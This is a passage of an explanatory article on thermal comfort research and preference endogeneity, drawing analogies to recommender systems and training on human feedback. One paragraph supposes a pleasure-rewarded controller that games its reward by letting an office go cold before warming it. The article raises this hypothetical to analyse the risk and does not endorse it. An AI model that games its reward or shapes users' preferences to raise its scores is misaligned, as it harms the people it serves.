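# Systems that change the preferences they are optimizing for, from thermal comfort to AI

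## Measuring thermal comfort and learning from people's reactions

Many systems adjust to people's reactions. A recommender system ranks videos by what viewers have watched, a company trains its chatbot on users' ratings, and an office's heating controls can follow the workers' comfort votes. The designers treat each reaction as evidence of what somebody wants. However, what people want can depend on what they have been getting, which is called preference endogeneity. When it does, the system helps produce the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Researchers on thermal comfort, who study when people find a room too warm, too cold or fine, have measured this dependence for decades with thermometers and questionnaires.

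An office might set its temperature by asking workers once an hour whether they would like the room warmer, cooler or unchanged, with a controller moving half a degree toward the majority. If every worker had a fixed ideal temperature, the controller would settle on a compromise and stay there. But if the votes depended partly on last month's temperatures, people who spent August at 26 °C would come to find 26 °C normal. An office that started at 22 °C and one that started at 26 °C could then both end up with a majority for "unchanged", and the operator could not tell from the votes which temperature had served the workers better.

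Ordinary buildings already contain a loop of this kind. Sun, Schiavon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Thinking* that temperature changes how people feel, and people who feel too warm open a window or turn down the thermostat, which changes the temperature. They calculated the comfortable range twice from one set of field data, first by regressing votes on temperature and then by regressing temperature on votes. The second range was 10 °C narrower. They suggest that this narrower range may show the conditions people choose when they have a lot of control. That remains a hypothesis, and noisy votes alone will make the two ranges differ, because with ordinary linear regression the ratio of their widths equals the squared correlation between votes and temperature.

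### Fanger's heat-balance model

In 1970 the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger published what is now the standard model for predicting thermal comfort. He based it on experiments in climate chambers, where the experimenter sets every condition and subjects report how warm they feel. This report is called thermal sensation and is usually given on a seven-point scale: cold (−3), cool (−2), slightly cool (−1), neutral (0), slightly warm (+1), warm (+2) and hot (+3).

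Fanger's model predicts the average vote of a large group from six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, mean radiant temperature (roughly, the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces, weighted by the body's exposure to their radiation), humidity and air speed. The other two, clothing insulation and metabolic rate, describe the person. Clothing insulation is measured in clo, where 1 clo is about the insulation of trousers, a long-sleeved shirt and a jacket. Metabolic rate is measured in mets, where 1 met is the heat a person gives off seated at rest, 58.2 watts per square metre of skin.

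The calculation begins with heat accounting. From the six inputs the engineer works out the thermal load, L. This is the heat the body produces minus the heat it would lose to the room if skin temperature and sweating stayed at the levels typical of a comfortable person doing the same activity. A second formula turns the load into a predicted mean vote, or PMV:

PMV = (0.303 × e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

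M is the metabolic rate in watts per square metre. The term in brackets shrinks as M grows, so a given surplus of heat moves the vote of an active person less than that of someone at a desk. A third formula gives the predicted percentage dissatisfied, or PPD:

PPD = 100 − 95 × e^(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

"Dissatisfied" here means anyone who votes outside the three middle points of the scale. Even at a PMV of zero, the formula gives 5% dissatisfied, because no single temperature suits everyone.

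*Thermal comfort in naturally ventilated buildings* (de Dear and Brager, 2002) calculates the PMV for a typical tropical office. The air and surfaces are at 26.7 °C, the air moves at 0.25 metres per second, and relative humidity is 50%. The workers' clothing insulation is 0.5 clo and their metabolic rate is 1.3 met. The resulting PMV is +0.5, halfway between neutral and slightly warm. At that metabolic rate, the bracketed term in the PMV equation is about 0.048, so the heat surplus is roughly 10 watts per square metre. The PPD is about 10%.

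Engineers still rely on this method. The fourth edition of the international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), specifies PMV and PPD for determining comfort. The model is a much poorer guide to individuals. Cheung, Schiavon and Parkinson (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, checked it against the largest collection of field votes and found that it predicted the actual sensation 34% of the time. On 41,977 records from China, *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* reports an accuracy of 41.2% in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling. This is a harsh test, because Fanger built the formula to predict group averages, and an average can be correct even when it doesn't match most people in the group. But the difference between the two kinds of building suggests that something in the setting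 matters beyond the six inputs.

### The adaptive model

The American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE) funded the study that followed up this clue. In *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference*, de Dear and Brager (1998) collected about 21,000 sets of raw data from 160 buildings on four continents, including buildings in Montreal, Athens, Bangkok and five cities in Pakistan. Office workers had filled in a questionnaire at their desks while instruments beside them measured the air conditions. De Dear and Brager (2001) report in *The adaptive model of thermal comfort and energy conservation* that the questionnaire included at least the seven-point sensation scale, a three-point preference scale ("I want cooler, no change, warmer") and checklists of clothing and activity.

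For each building, they averaged the sensation votes at every half-degree of indoor temperature, fitted a straight line through the averages, and found the temperature at which the line crossed zero. This is the building's neutral temperature, at which its occupants on average feel neither warm nor cool. The slope of the line measures how sensitive they are to changes in temperature. The average slope was 0.51 scale points per degree in buildings with central air conditioning and 0.27 in buildings that people ventilated by opening windows. A two-degree departure from the neutral temperature therefore shifted the average vote by about one point in the first group and about half a point in the second.

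The next step was to regress the comfort temperatures of the buildings on the weather outside. In its final form, which de Dear and Brager gave in 2002 for naturally ventilated buildings, the line is

comfort temperature = 0.31 × mean monthly outdoor temperature + 17.8

with everything in degrees Celsius. In a month that averages 20 °C outdoors the predicted optimum indoors is 24.0 °C, and in a month that averages 30 °C it is 27.1 °C. The fit was good for field data on human opinion: outdoor temperature accounted for 70% of the variance between buildings. They had first used an index that also included humidity, and dropped it because practicing engineers would not have the software to calculate it.

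The paper became influential for its comparison of this line with Fanger's predictions. In the air-conditioned buildings, PMV predicted the observed comfort temperatures almost perfectly. Occupants there wore lighter clothes in warm weather, and PMV already includes clothing as an input, so no further explanation was needed. In the naturally ventilated buildings, the observed line was nearly twice as steep as the predicted one, so clothing and air speed explained only about half of the effect of climate. For example, PMV rates the tropical office above at +0.5, while the adaptive model rates it as optimal.

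De Dear and Brager attributed the missing half to expectations by elimination, because chamber experiments had found that bodily acclimatization had little effect at moderate temperatures. That argument depends on ruling out other explanations, and Fanger and Jørn Toftum soon proposed one: people in hot climates work more slowly, so researchers had overestimated their metabolic rates by about 10%. De Dear and Brager answered that metabolism could explain their tropical example only if the rate fell from 1.3 to 1.05 met, a cut of 20%, and that by the same logic office workers in cool places would have to burn 1.6 met at the same kind of desk job. Their reply is fairly strong evidence that metabolism isn't the whole explanation, but no one had measured expectation itself. Later work has shifted attention from outdoor weather to the indoor temperatures people have recently lived with.

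Adaptation also had limits in these data. Where the average outdoor temperature exceeded 23 °C, many of the naturally ventilated buildings were around 30 °C inside, and their occupants voted close to "slightly warm" on average.

The 1998 paper ends by proposing a field experiment. Occupants of air-conditioned buildings seemed closely adapted to the narrow range of 22 to 24 °C they were receiving, which took a lot of energy to maintain. De Dear and Brager suggested using an algorithm to move the set-points of such buildings outside that range, following the weather, to find out how far people's comfort would shift with them. This bears directly on the office controller because it would test whether an algorithm could be used to change occupants' preferences deliberately.

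### ASHRAE Standard 55

Standard 55 specifies which indoor conditions count as comfortable. ASHRAE first published it in 1966, and compliance is voluntary unless a law requires it. After years of committee work, the adaptive model entered the standard in 2004 as an alternative to PMV for naturally ventilated spaces. According to de Dear and Brager, several committee members found the cool end of the model's graph too extreme regardless of the data, and the committee cut it off at an outdoor average of 10 °C, although the measurements went down to 5 °C. The hot end stopped at an outdoor average of about 33 °C. Above that, designers had to use PMV, and the highest permitted indoor temperature fell from about 31.5 °C to about 26 °C.

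The current edition of ASHRAE's *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy* (2023) reduces the calculation methods to two, "standard" and "adaptive". Its stated purpose is to specify conditions that satisfy a majority of occupants. Rupp, Kim and colleagues note in *Ten questions concerning the application of adaptive thermal comfort in mixed-mode buildings* (2025) that the adaptive method still applies only to naturally ventilated buildings, or to periods when heating and cooling are off. They want to extend it to buildings that switch between open windows and air conditioning, and the standard mentions ongoing research on this.

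ASHRAE amended the 2023 edition twice on August 31, 2026, both times to change how people are surveyed. Addendum a (ASHRAE, 2026) adds an optional question on "thermal disposition", or whether people consider themselves more sensitive to heat or cold than others. Addendum b (ASHRAE, 2026) replaces the old rule on response rates with a minimum sample, n = 96 / (1 + 95/P), where P is the number of people in the target group. For a survey sent to all 1,000 occupants of a building, this lowers the minimum from more than 350 answers to 88, enough for a margin of error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

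### What a comfort vote measures

De Dear and Brager note that the standard never precisely defined "acceptability". The profession instead assumed that acceptable means satisfied, and that satisfied means a sensation vote of slightly cool, neutral or slightly warm. In an interview with the journal of REHVA, the European federation of heating and ventilation associations, de Dear calls "thermal comfort" an almost meaningless term that covers several different judgments.

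Sensation is how warm or cool a person feels, regardless of whether they like it. Preference is how they would change the room now, if at all. Acceptability is whether they find the conditions good enough. Satisfaction is their overall judgment, which surveys often collect for a whole season. Pleasure is enjoyment of a thermal experience, and standard surveys seldom measure it.

Sensation and preference differed in the 1998 data. In air-conditioned buildings, the preferred temperature minus the neutral temperature followed 0.95 − 0.07 × the outdoor temperature (on the index that includes humidity). When it was 0 °C outside, people preferred a room about one degree warmer than the one they called neutral, and at 28 °C they preferred one about a degree cooler. A controller that aimed to make every vote "neutral" would have left both groups wanting a different temperature. De Dear and Brager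 found no such pattern in naturally ventilated buildings and said they could not explain the difference.

The other distinctions are easier to see in invented cases. On a hot July afternoon, an office worker votes "warm" but rates the room acceptable because it is July, though she would prefer it cooler. Neither her sensation nor her preference could be inferred from her acceptability rating. Her colleague's heating fails every Monday morning. On Wednesday he votes neutral, wants no change and finds the room acceptable, but in the annual survey he reports that he is dissatisfied with the heating. A third worker sits in evenly air-conditioned rooms all year. She feels neutral, wants no change, finds the room acceptable and is satisfied with the building, but she never enjoys the temperature.

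De Dear and Brager compared occupants' own ratings of acceptability with how often their buildings met the comfort zone of Standard 55, and found no relationship. About 80% of occupants called conditions acceptable, however well or badly the building complied. The number of buildings was small, so this is weak evidence against the standard, but it left de Dear and Brager without usable data on acceptability. They inferred it from votes on thermal sensation instead. They assumed, as Fanger had, that 10% of a group is dissatisfied when its average vote is within half a point of neutral, and 20% when it is within 0.85 points. Averaged over the naturally ventilated buildings, this gave bands about 5 °C and 7 °C wide around the comfort temperature, which they proposed as the limits of 90% and 80% "acceptability". These limits are therefore based on how warm or cold occupants felt, not on whether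 they rated conditions acceptable.

Thermal pleasure is the response that differs most from feeling neutral. The physiologist Michel Cabanac described an effect called alliesthesia, in which the same stimulus feels pleasant or unpleasant depending on whether it brings the body back toward balance. A hot mug feels good in cold hands but unpleasant on a hot day. De Dear told REHVA that he read Cabanac's work as a doctoral student in the early 1980s and sensed that it was important, but didn't know what to do with it. Its relevance became clear to him many years later, when he felt a warm breeze off the harbor during an outdoor concert on the steps of the Sydney Opera House. His other examples include the open fire and the traditional Japanese house, where people heat a small spot and leave the rest of the room cold. A cool head with warm feet can also be pleasant, and for longer, because the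 contrast is between parts of the body rather than between one moment and the next.

His interviewer objected that pleasure of this sort seems to require some discomfort first. De Dear called the point reasonable and mostly conceded it by returning to his example of a cold room with a local heater. His evidence is recollection and example, though anyone who has come in from the snow can add their own. If pleasure does depend on prior discomfort, a controller that learns from people's reactions and is rewarded for their pleasure could score higher by letting the office go cold and then warming it than by keeping it comfortable all day.

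### Comfort votes as training signals

In machine learning terms, the controller's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes, such as the temperature, the hour and the latest votes. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, such as the share of workers who vote "no change". In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

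The *horizon* determines how much of the future enters that total. With a horizon of H hours, training favors policies with a high r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, where r₁ is the reward in the first hour, r₂ in the second, and so on. If the horizon is one hour, only the next vote counts. If it is a year, this winter's temperatures can also affect the total by changing how people vote next spring. A controller with a short horizon may still alter what its occupants prefer, but training gives it no credit for the later votes that result.

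Asking people after every action is slow and expensive, so developers often collect a limited number of judgments and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. In the form of *training on human feedback* best known from chatbots, the chatbot first produces several answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some methods leave out the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons.

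PMV does a similar job for buildings. It predicts the vote, so an engineer can design for the vote without asking anybody. Unlike most reward models, it has the physics of heat loss built in, but its predictions still held up best in sealed offices, which resemble the chambers where the original subjects voted, and went wrong in buildings with windows that open. The errors arose because engineers applied a model based on votes in one kind of setting to a different kind, not because the subjects' answers were wrong.

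Each kind of comfort judgment has a rough counterpart among the signals that AI systems learn from.

| Comfort judgment | How researchers ask | Nearest signal for an AI system | What the signal leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensation | "Cold" to "hot", right now | A user's remark that an answer was long or a video slow | Whether the user minded |
| Preference | Warmer, cooler or no change | A choice between two answers, or a click on one item in a list | Whether any of the options was good enough |
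| Acceptability | Acceptable or not | A thumbs-down or a complaint | The views of people who put up with it in silence |
| Satisfaction | A survey about the building over months | A star rating or a renewed subscription | Which action earned the verdict |
| Pleasure | Seldom asked | A "like", a replay | How the user felt beforehand, and for how long afterward |

Clicks correspond least closely to comfort surveys. Occupants answering a survey know what they are being asked, but people click for their own reasons, and the developer has to guess what a click means. The closest equivalent in a building is opening a window, which people may do because the room is too warm, because they want fresh air, or because they are tired of the fan's noise.

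The results also depend on who answers. Standard 55 now specifies how many occupants must respond before conclusions can be drawn about the building. A developer receives ratings and complaints only from users who choose to send them, and hearing from more of these users does not make up for the people who never respond.

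## Preferences that form around the conditions people live in

The adaptive model predicts comfort from the weather outside, but office workers spend most of the workday indoors. If people get used to what they experience, the temperature inside their building should predict their comfort better, and it does, by a wide margin. It is harder to establish whether buildings change what their occupants want, because several other processes would produce the same pattern.

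### Preference endogeneity and its rivals

In the strict sense, a preference is a ranking, such as which of two temperatures a person would rather have given the same clothes, activity and air movement. If that preference is endogenous, an office worker who spent the summer at 26 °C would choose a different temperature in September than if she had spent it at 22 °C.

A toy model makes the idea more exact. Let N be the temperature a worker prefers and T the temperature of the room, and suppose that each week her preference moves a fraction a of the way toward the room:

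N next week = N + a × (T − N)

If a is zero, her preference doesn't change. If a is 0.1 and she starts out preferring 22 °C but the room is kept at 26 °C, she prefers 23.4 °C after four weeks and 24.9 °C after twelve.

Now let a controller move the room toward her preference at the same time, by a fraction c of the gap each week. The two meet at

(a × starting room temperature + c × starting preference) / (a + c)

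With a at 0.1 and c at 0.3, the room temperature and her preference meet at 23 °C. If the room had started at 22 °C, it would have stayed there. With a slower controller, with c at 0.1, they would meet at 24 °C because she would do more of the adjusting. The numbers are invented and real people don't adapt this smoothly, but in all three cases she ends up fully satisfied, so we couldn't tell from her final votes how far her preference had moved.

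Five other processes can make people's answers follow their conditions without any such change in preference.

People's stated preferences can change because they learn about a preference that is itself fixed. Someone who grew up in unheated rooms may not know how much she would like a heated one until she has spent a winter in it. Her answers about what she prefers then change because she knows more, and moving back to a cold house would not change them again.

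A person with a stable preference can also want different temperatures in different contexts. A man who likes 21 °C in a sweater and 25 °C in a T-shirt has one consistent preference that covers both. He will vote differently in January and July even if his experience of winter has never affected what he wants in summer.

People also acclimatize physically to heat. After some time in it, they sweat sooner and more, so a warm room strains them less. They still want to feel neutral, but a different temperature now makes them feel that way. This could count as endogeneity, since the preferred temperature depends on past conditions. But it has no obvious counterpart in people's reactions to videos or chatbots, so how much of the adaptation is physical matters here.

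People may also change how they use the rating scale. De Dear, in *Creating the Evidence for Adaptive Comfort*, draws on the psychologist Harry Helson's theory that people judge every stimulus against a baseline set by their past experience. De Dear's example is a traffic jam on the Sydney Harbour Bridge that would be normal traffic on Delhi's ring road. But a driver from Delhi could rate Sydney's traffic as light and still want less of it. Similarly, a person who has experienced much hotter rooms may call 28 °C "neutral" but still choose 24 °C if offered it.

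The last rival explanation is selection. People may choose rooms they already like, or set the thermostat to suit themselves. Preferences and temperatures will then match because the preferences determined the temperatures.

### Comfort and indoor temperature in offices

In *Nudging the Adaptive Thermal Comfort Model*, Parkinson, de Dear and Brager (2020) repeated the 1998 analysis on a much larger database. They used 60,321 questionnaire records from offices, each with an indoor air temperature taken at the same time. The database didn't identify individual buildings, so they inferred 135 of them from the publication, city, type of cooling and season. They excluded 28 because the votes gave no statistically significant line from which to calculate a neutral temperature, and another 15 because outdoor temperatures were beyond the range of the original model, which left 92.

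They first plotted each building's neutral temperature against the average outdoor temperature that month, as in 1998, and then against its average indoor temperature. The table gives the share of the variance in neutral temperature between buildings that each average accounted for.

| Type of building | Outdoor temperature | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Air-conditioned | 31% | 96% |
| Mixed-mode | 53% | 97% |
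| Naturally ventilated | 44% | 98% |

Occupants felt neutral at close to the average temperature of their own building, and the line relating the two temperatures had the same slope for all three types of building. De Dear writes that the result for air-conditioned buildings shocked him, because he had believed adaptation mattered only where people rely on natural ventilation. A model based on outdoor temperature misses this effect because air conditioning keeps a building at about the same temperature all year, which makes the weather outside a poor measure of what its occupants have experienced.

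It is unusual for anything to account for 96% of the variance in people's opinions, and the way researchers calculate neutral temperature helps to explain it. A fitted line always passes through the average of its points, so for each building

neutral temperature = average indoor temperature − (average vote / slope)

This doesn't make the result an artifact. If everyone had a fixed preference for 23 °C, average votes would rise with building temperature by just enough to keep the neutral temperature at 23 °C, and the plot would be flat. But the near-perfect fit means only that average votes were close to neutral in both cool and warm buildings. Occupants might have adapted, dressed for the room, adjusted the thermostat, or used "neutral" to mean "the usual". The average indoor temperature also came from the same measurements as the votes, often made over only a few days, so it is only a proxy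 for the conditions people had lived with.

An early objection to this kind of graph was that it left out clothing. The British researcher Michael Humphreys, who found almost the same relationship in the 1970s, liked to tell how Fanger criticized both axes of his graph at a conference. His complaint was that Humphreys had left out the other five inputs to PMV, including clothing.

Parkinson and colleagues checked how much these inputs matter with the standard effective temperature (SET), an index that combines all six into one equivalent temperature. On the 46,280 records with enough data, the slope of comfort against outdoor temperature fell from 0.28 to 0.18 in naturally ventilated buildings and from 0.24 to 0.16 in mixed-mode buildings. So clothing, air movement and humidity accounted for about a third of the effect of climate, whereas de Dear and Brager had estimated half using PMV. Parkinson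 and colleagues did not report the same correction for the indoor plot, so the figures of 96% to 98% still include whatever people achieved by changing clothes or turning on a fan.

#### Whether preferences set the temperature

The causation could also run from preference to temperature. Sun and colleagues analyzed both directions using data from an air-conditioned office in Malaysia, where half of the 90 occupants said they had changed the thermostat when they felt hot. The neutral temperature was 27 °C by the usual method and 25 °C by the reverse one. The data don't show which is right, because nobody recorded who changed the thermostat and when.

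The best evidence against this objection comes from naturally ventilated buildings. When offices without air conditioning in India or Thailand were at 30 °C, it was mostly because of the weather, not because the workers liked that temperature. Yet the relationship between indoor temperature and comfort was as strong as in buildings with thermostats. People who can't stand the heat may look for work elsewhere, but a great many would have to do so to produce a relationship this strong. Thermostats are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although they may well contribute in air-conditioned offices.

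There is also evidence that people don't adapt to everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite the General Services Administration, which manages the US government's buildings. It considered temperatures of up to 25.6 °C optimal for offices in summer but kept many of its buildings well below that, and 61% of the users felt too cold. If people fully adapted to the temperature of their building, most of them should have felt neither too warm nor too cold. Perhaps they dressed for the weather outside, or coming in from the heat kept making the offices feel cold by contrast.

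### Migrants between heated and unheated homes

China's district heating policy created something close to a natural experiment. Since the 1950s the government has piped heat from central plants into homes in cities north of the Huai River, but not in those to the south. In winter, rooms in northern cities are around 20 °C, with a relative humidity of about 30%. In Shanghai, Chongqing and Changsha, where winters are also cold, rooms are typically 8 to 14 °C and the humidity is about 70%. The residents did not choose this difference, so comparing them is more informative than comparing people who bought heaters with people who didn't.

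*Indoor climate experience, migration, and thermal comfort expectation in buildings* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2018) surveyed people online over two winters, from 2014 to 2016. It excluded southerners who had radiators or floor heating and northerners without district heating, which left 4,411 of 5,168 respondents, mostly in their twenties. Some had always lived in the north, some always in the south, and some had moved from one to the other. Everyone rated the general winter conditions in their hometown and in their current home on seven-point scales. The table shows average comfort, from −3 (very uncomfortable) to +3 (very comfortable).

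| Group | People | Temperature, north | Temperature, south | Humidity, north | Humidity, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the north | 988 | 0.68 | | 0.61 | |
| Always in the south | 1,616 | | 0.20 | | 0.88 |
| Moved north to south | 669 | 1.19 | −0.32 | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| Moved south to north | 1,138 | 0.85 | −0.42 | −0.13 | 0.39 |

Lifelong southerners cast 74% of their sensation votes on the cold side of neutral, and their average vote was −1.17, compared with 0.08 among lifelong northerners. But 60% of them were comfortable, compared with 71% in the north, which is a small difference given that the southern rooms were around 10 °C colder. (Both comfort figures count half of the "unclear" votes as comfortable.) The survey did not ask what people wore, and padded jackets indoors could explain much of the southerners' comfort.

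The paper's text describes the difference in comfort between the two lifelong groups as insignificant, but its table gives p = 0.041, which is below the paper's threshold of 0.05. Even that p-value seems much too high. With averages of 0.68 and 0.20, standard deviations of about 1.4 and this many people, the difference is more than eight standard errors, so p should be far below 0.001. The northerners were clearly more comfortable, so the survey supports the conclusion that the southerners had partly adapted, but not that they were just as content.

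#### How demanding each group was

Luo and colleagues also wanted to know whether warm rooms make people harder to please, so they devised a "demand factor". For each group, they took the percentage of people who were uncomfortable at each of the seven sensation votes, added up the percentages, and divided the total by the same total for all respondents. A group with a factor above 1 is more likely than average to be uncomfortable at a given feeling of warmth or cold. Lifelong northerners scored 1.13 and lifelong southerners 0.80.

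A weakness of the measure is that it counts all seven vote categories equally, however few people choose them. Lifelong southerners cast only 17 of their 3,238 votes for "warm" or "hot", yet these two categories account for 50 of the 70 percentage points by which the southern total falls short of the overall one. Without them, the southern factor would be 0.91. The two groups were much alike in categories where both cast plenty of votes. Among people who felt slightly cool, 44% of northerners and 41% of southerners were uncomfortable, as were 15% and 14% of those who felt neutral. The difference was larger among people who felt cool, at 65% and 52%. Northerners do seem somewhat harder to please when they are more than slightly cool, but the two demand factors exaggerate the contrast.

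#### The asymmetry

The survey's best-known result is that southerners who moved north adapted faster than northerners who moved south. Among northerners who had lived in the south for less than a year, 30.4% were comfortable there. The share rose with each additional year, reaching 58.9% among those who had stayed more than four years, close to the figure for lifelong southerners. Among southerners who had moved north, between 72.5% and 82.6% were comfortable, with no trend over time. Their demand factor rose to about the northern level within the first year, while the demand factor of northerners in the south fell only slowly. Luo, de Dear and colleagues (2016) had already reported this asymmetry in *The dynamics of thermal comfort expectations*, based on a first analysis of the survey. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2016) collected over 2,000 responses from students in teaching buildings and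 likewise concluded that people used to good indoor conditions can get used to poorer ones, but need time.

In the 2018 paper, Luo and colleagues compare the asymmetry to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Part of the asymmetry may simply arise because a cold person who enters a warm room is comfortable at once and doesn't need to adapt. High comfort among new arrivals in the north therefore isn't evidence that their preferences changed quickly. The rise in their demand factor is better evidence because it suggests that they became less tolerant of feeling cold, though it comes from the same imperfect measure.

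The slow improvement among northerners in the south also has other possible explanations. The survey compared 106 recent arrivals with 216 different people who had stayed for more than four years, and those who hated the cold most may have left by then. Others may have bought a better electric heater. Nobody measured room temperatures, and ratings of former homes relied on memory. Northerners remembered their warm former homes fondly, and southerners remembered their cold ones badly. Both sets of remembered ratings were more extreme than those from migrants living in the same region at the time, which suggests that contrast with the present had influenced the migrants' memories.

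#### Humidity

Comparing the results for temperature and humidity helps to separate endogeneity from learning. Migrants had lived in both regions, and wherever they had grown up, they found the temperature of northern rooms more comfortable. One would expect this if most people have a similar preference for about 20 °C over about 11 °C and southerners hadn't had the chance to discover it. But even after living in both regions, migrants disagreed about humidity: those raised in the dry north preferred the north, and those raised in the humid south preferred the south.

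Their demand factors for humidity rose after a move in either direction and then declined over several years, so neither direction was easy. Luo and colleagues explain this by noting that both regions are some way from an ideal humidity of about 50%, whereas for temperature one region is plainly better. If that is right, the asymmetry applies only where people can agree on which conditions are better. Where they can't, what they grew up with counts for more. The humidity result is the survey's strongest evidence for endogenous preferences, although humidity mattered less to people than temperature did. Its correlation with overall acceptance was below 0.5, compared with about 0.8 or more for temperature.

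### Studies that follow people or hold the room constant

Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids having to compare short-term residents with a different group of long-term residents. In *Exploring the Link between Thermal Experience and Adaptation to a New Climate*, Amin, Teli and James (2018) surveyed 47 students in a hall of residence in Southampton, England, four times between October 2015 and April 2016. The students had similar rooms, each with a window that opened and a radiator they could control. A logger recorded the air temperature every five minutes.

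Students who had been living in the south of England kept their rooms at 22.6 °C on average in November. Newcomers from places with winters at least as cold kept theirs at 24.7 °C. Most of these newcomers came from China, and 94% had lived with heating at home, often in buildings where residents can't turn it down. By March, the first group's rooms averaged 23.4 °C and the newcomers' averaged 25.4 °C. The newcomers had not moved toward local habits, and their room and comfort temperatures changed little in six months.

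These students seem to have brought their old indoor climate with them. This supports the idea that past conditions shape later choices, but it also shows selection, since the students were now setting the temperatures to which they might otherwise have adapted. Amin and colleagues say that the direction of causation is unclear. They also raise the possibility that some students didn't know how to use the controls, because newcomers from cold countries often had rooms warmer than they would have found comfortable, judging by their votes. Those rooms may have been warm because students were in the habit of leaving the radiator on, rather than because they preferred the heat.

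Jowkar instead compared people with different histories in the same rooms. From a survey of 3,452 students in UK classrooms, she analyzed 1,225 who had lived in the country for less than three years, grouped by whether they came from a warmer, similar or cooler climate. Their backgrounds affected their comfort temperature, their preferences and what they found acceptable. Students don't set the temperature of a lecture room, so their choice of temperature can't explain this. But they do choose their clothes, and they may translate "warm" differently, either of which could contribute to the result.

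#### Separating body and mind

Experimenters can control more of this in climate chambers. In *Perceptive and physiological adaptation of migrants with different thermal experiences*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested migrants repeatedly over the days, weeks, months and seasons after they moved to a cold region of China. They measured the migrants' physical responses as well as their judgments. Migrants from the south adapted mainly psychologically, and those from the north mainly physiologically. Adaptation to cold also required a larger difference between the old and new conditions than adaptation to heat did.

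This weakens de Dear and Brager's argument for the role of expectations, which depended on ruling out acclimatization. For some of these migrants, acclimatization played the larger part, so researchers need to measure it each time.

Older chamber research presents a more serious challenge. According to ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort*, a chapter of its handbook, people around the world choose very similar temperatures when clothing, activity, humidity and air movement are the same. Having people choose a temperature avoids the ambiguity of the rating scale. If years in a hot country had given people a lasting preference for warmth, they should have chosen higher temperatures in the chamber.

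This result and the office data can both be right if much of the difference comes from the setting rather than the person. A worker may find 29 °C fine at her usual desk in Bangkok, with a fan and an open window, and still choose 25 °C in a sealed laboratory. Her preference would then be stable but dependent on context, and the office data would overstate how much buildings change people. The students in Southampton suggest that some of the difference does belong to the person, because their differences persisted when they moved to identical rooms. But those differences were only about 2 °C, much less than the range of comfort temperatures across the world's offices.

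#### A year in one office

Recent work shows how quickly people respond without any lasting change of preference. In *Adaptive resilience of indoor thermal comfort in a mixed-mode office*, Bavaresco, Loeser and colleagues (2026) studied 21 workers in Florianópolis, in southern Brazil, during 2023, when El Niño brought unusual heat. On experimental days, participants filled in a questionnaire every half hour and wore temperature sensors on ten parts of the body. They gave 1,786 responses in total, though not everyone took part in every season.

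On days that were hotter than the ten-year average, people wore less in every season, by between 0.04 clo in summer, when they already wore little, and 0.27 clo in spring. Their skin was 0.29 °C warmer on average, and the air around them moved faster. The SET at which they wanted no change fell from 25.75 to 24.79 °C. Since SET accounts for clothing and air movement, this means people wanted cooler conditions on hot days, the opposite of what adaptation to warmth would predict. This is probably because a single hot day makes people want relief but is too short for them to adapt.

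The estimated difference in neutral SET on hot days depends on the assumed direction of causation. Bavaresco and colleagues found that it was 1.12 °C lower on hot days assuming that thermal sensation votes respond to conditions, but 0.12 °C higher assuming that conditions respond to votes. In an office where people open windows and run the air conditioning themselves, votes and conditions affect each other throughout the day.

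### Air conditioning and rising expectations

If comfortable rooms make people more demanding, air conditioning could create part of the demand it satisfies. Researchers have debated this possibility for decades under the name "addiction", which Luo and colleagues trace to work on American households in the 1990s. In 2010, Cândido, de Dear and colleagues took up the question in *Cooling exposure in hot humid climates*, a study in Maceió, a city in northeastern Brazil. They collected 975 questionnaires in naturally ventilated buildings and compared the temperature preferences of people with and without air conditioning at work.

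Because the comparison puts both groups in the same kind of building, current conditions can't explain the difference between them, but it doesn't show how that difference arose. People who dislike heat may look for air-conditioned jobs, and those who have just left a cold office may find any warm room unpleasant for a while. Buonocore, De Vecchi and colleagues addressed the second problem in a later study of Brazilian classrooms, which recorded students' exposure to air conditioning shortly before the survey separately from their long-term use. The distinction matters because the effect of an hour in a cold room fades within hours, while a habit formed over years could affect whether someone buys an air conditioner. *Climate chamber investigation of the effect of indoor thermal histories* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a feedback loop in the part of China with hot summers and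 cold winters, where changes in indoor conditions have altered how people adapt to the seasons, and this leads them to use more air conditioning.

Historical records fit this account. Luo and colleagues compiled winter indoor temperatures from the United States, Britain, northern Japan and China, which have risen over the decades toward about 20 °C. Hellwig (2020) notes that indoor temperatures during the heating season are still rising and that buildings use more energy than planned as a result. The temperatures people found comfortable in heated and cooled offices also varied much less in the 1990s than in the 1970s.

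But history alone can't show that people's preferences changed. Families in cold houses may always have wanted 20 °C and been unable to afford it. In one forecast for Mexico, where 13% of homes had air conditioning in 2012, ownership in warm areas rises by 2.7 percentage points for every additional $1,000 of annual household income. People would behave this way if they had always wanted air conditioning and only lacked the money, but also if each purchase made them and their neighbors less willing to do without it.

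#### Tighter control without more satisfaction

More surprisingly, controlling conditions more closely brings little benefit in buildings that already have good equipment. International and European standards have sorted buildings into classes by how closely they control conditions. Class A permits the narrowest range and needs the most energy, while class C permits the widest. Arens, Humphreys and colleagues (2010), in *Are 'class A' temperature requirements realistic or desirable?*, checked three databases of occupant satisfaction and found that class A gave people no benefit and that the differences between classes B and C were small. *A data-driven approach to defining acceptable temperature ranges in buildings*, which analyzed the larger global database, also concluded that these classes are unsuitable as criteria for compliance.

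About 20% of occupants in tightly controlled buildings complain, however precise the control. Luo and colleagues suggest this may be because these occupants come to expect more. If so, continually improving a system's service would not make its users happier.

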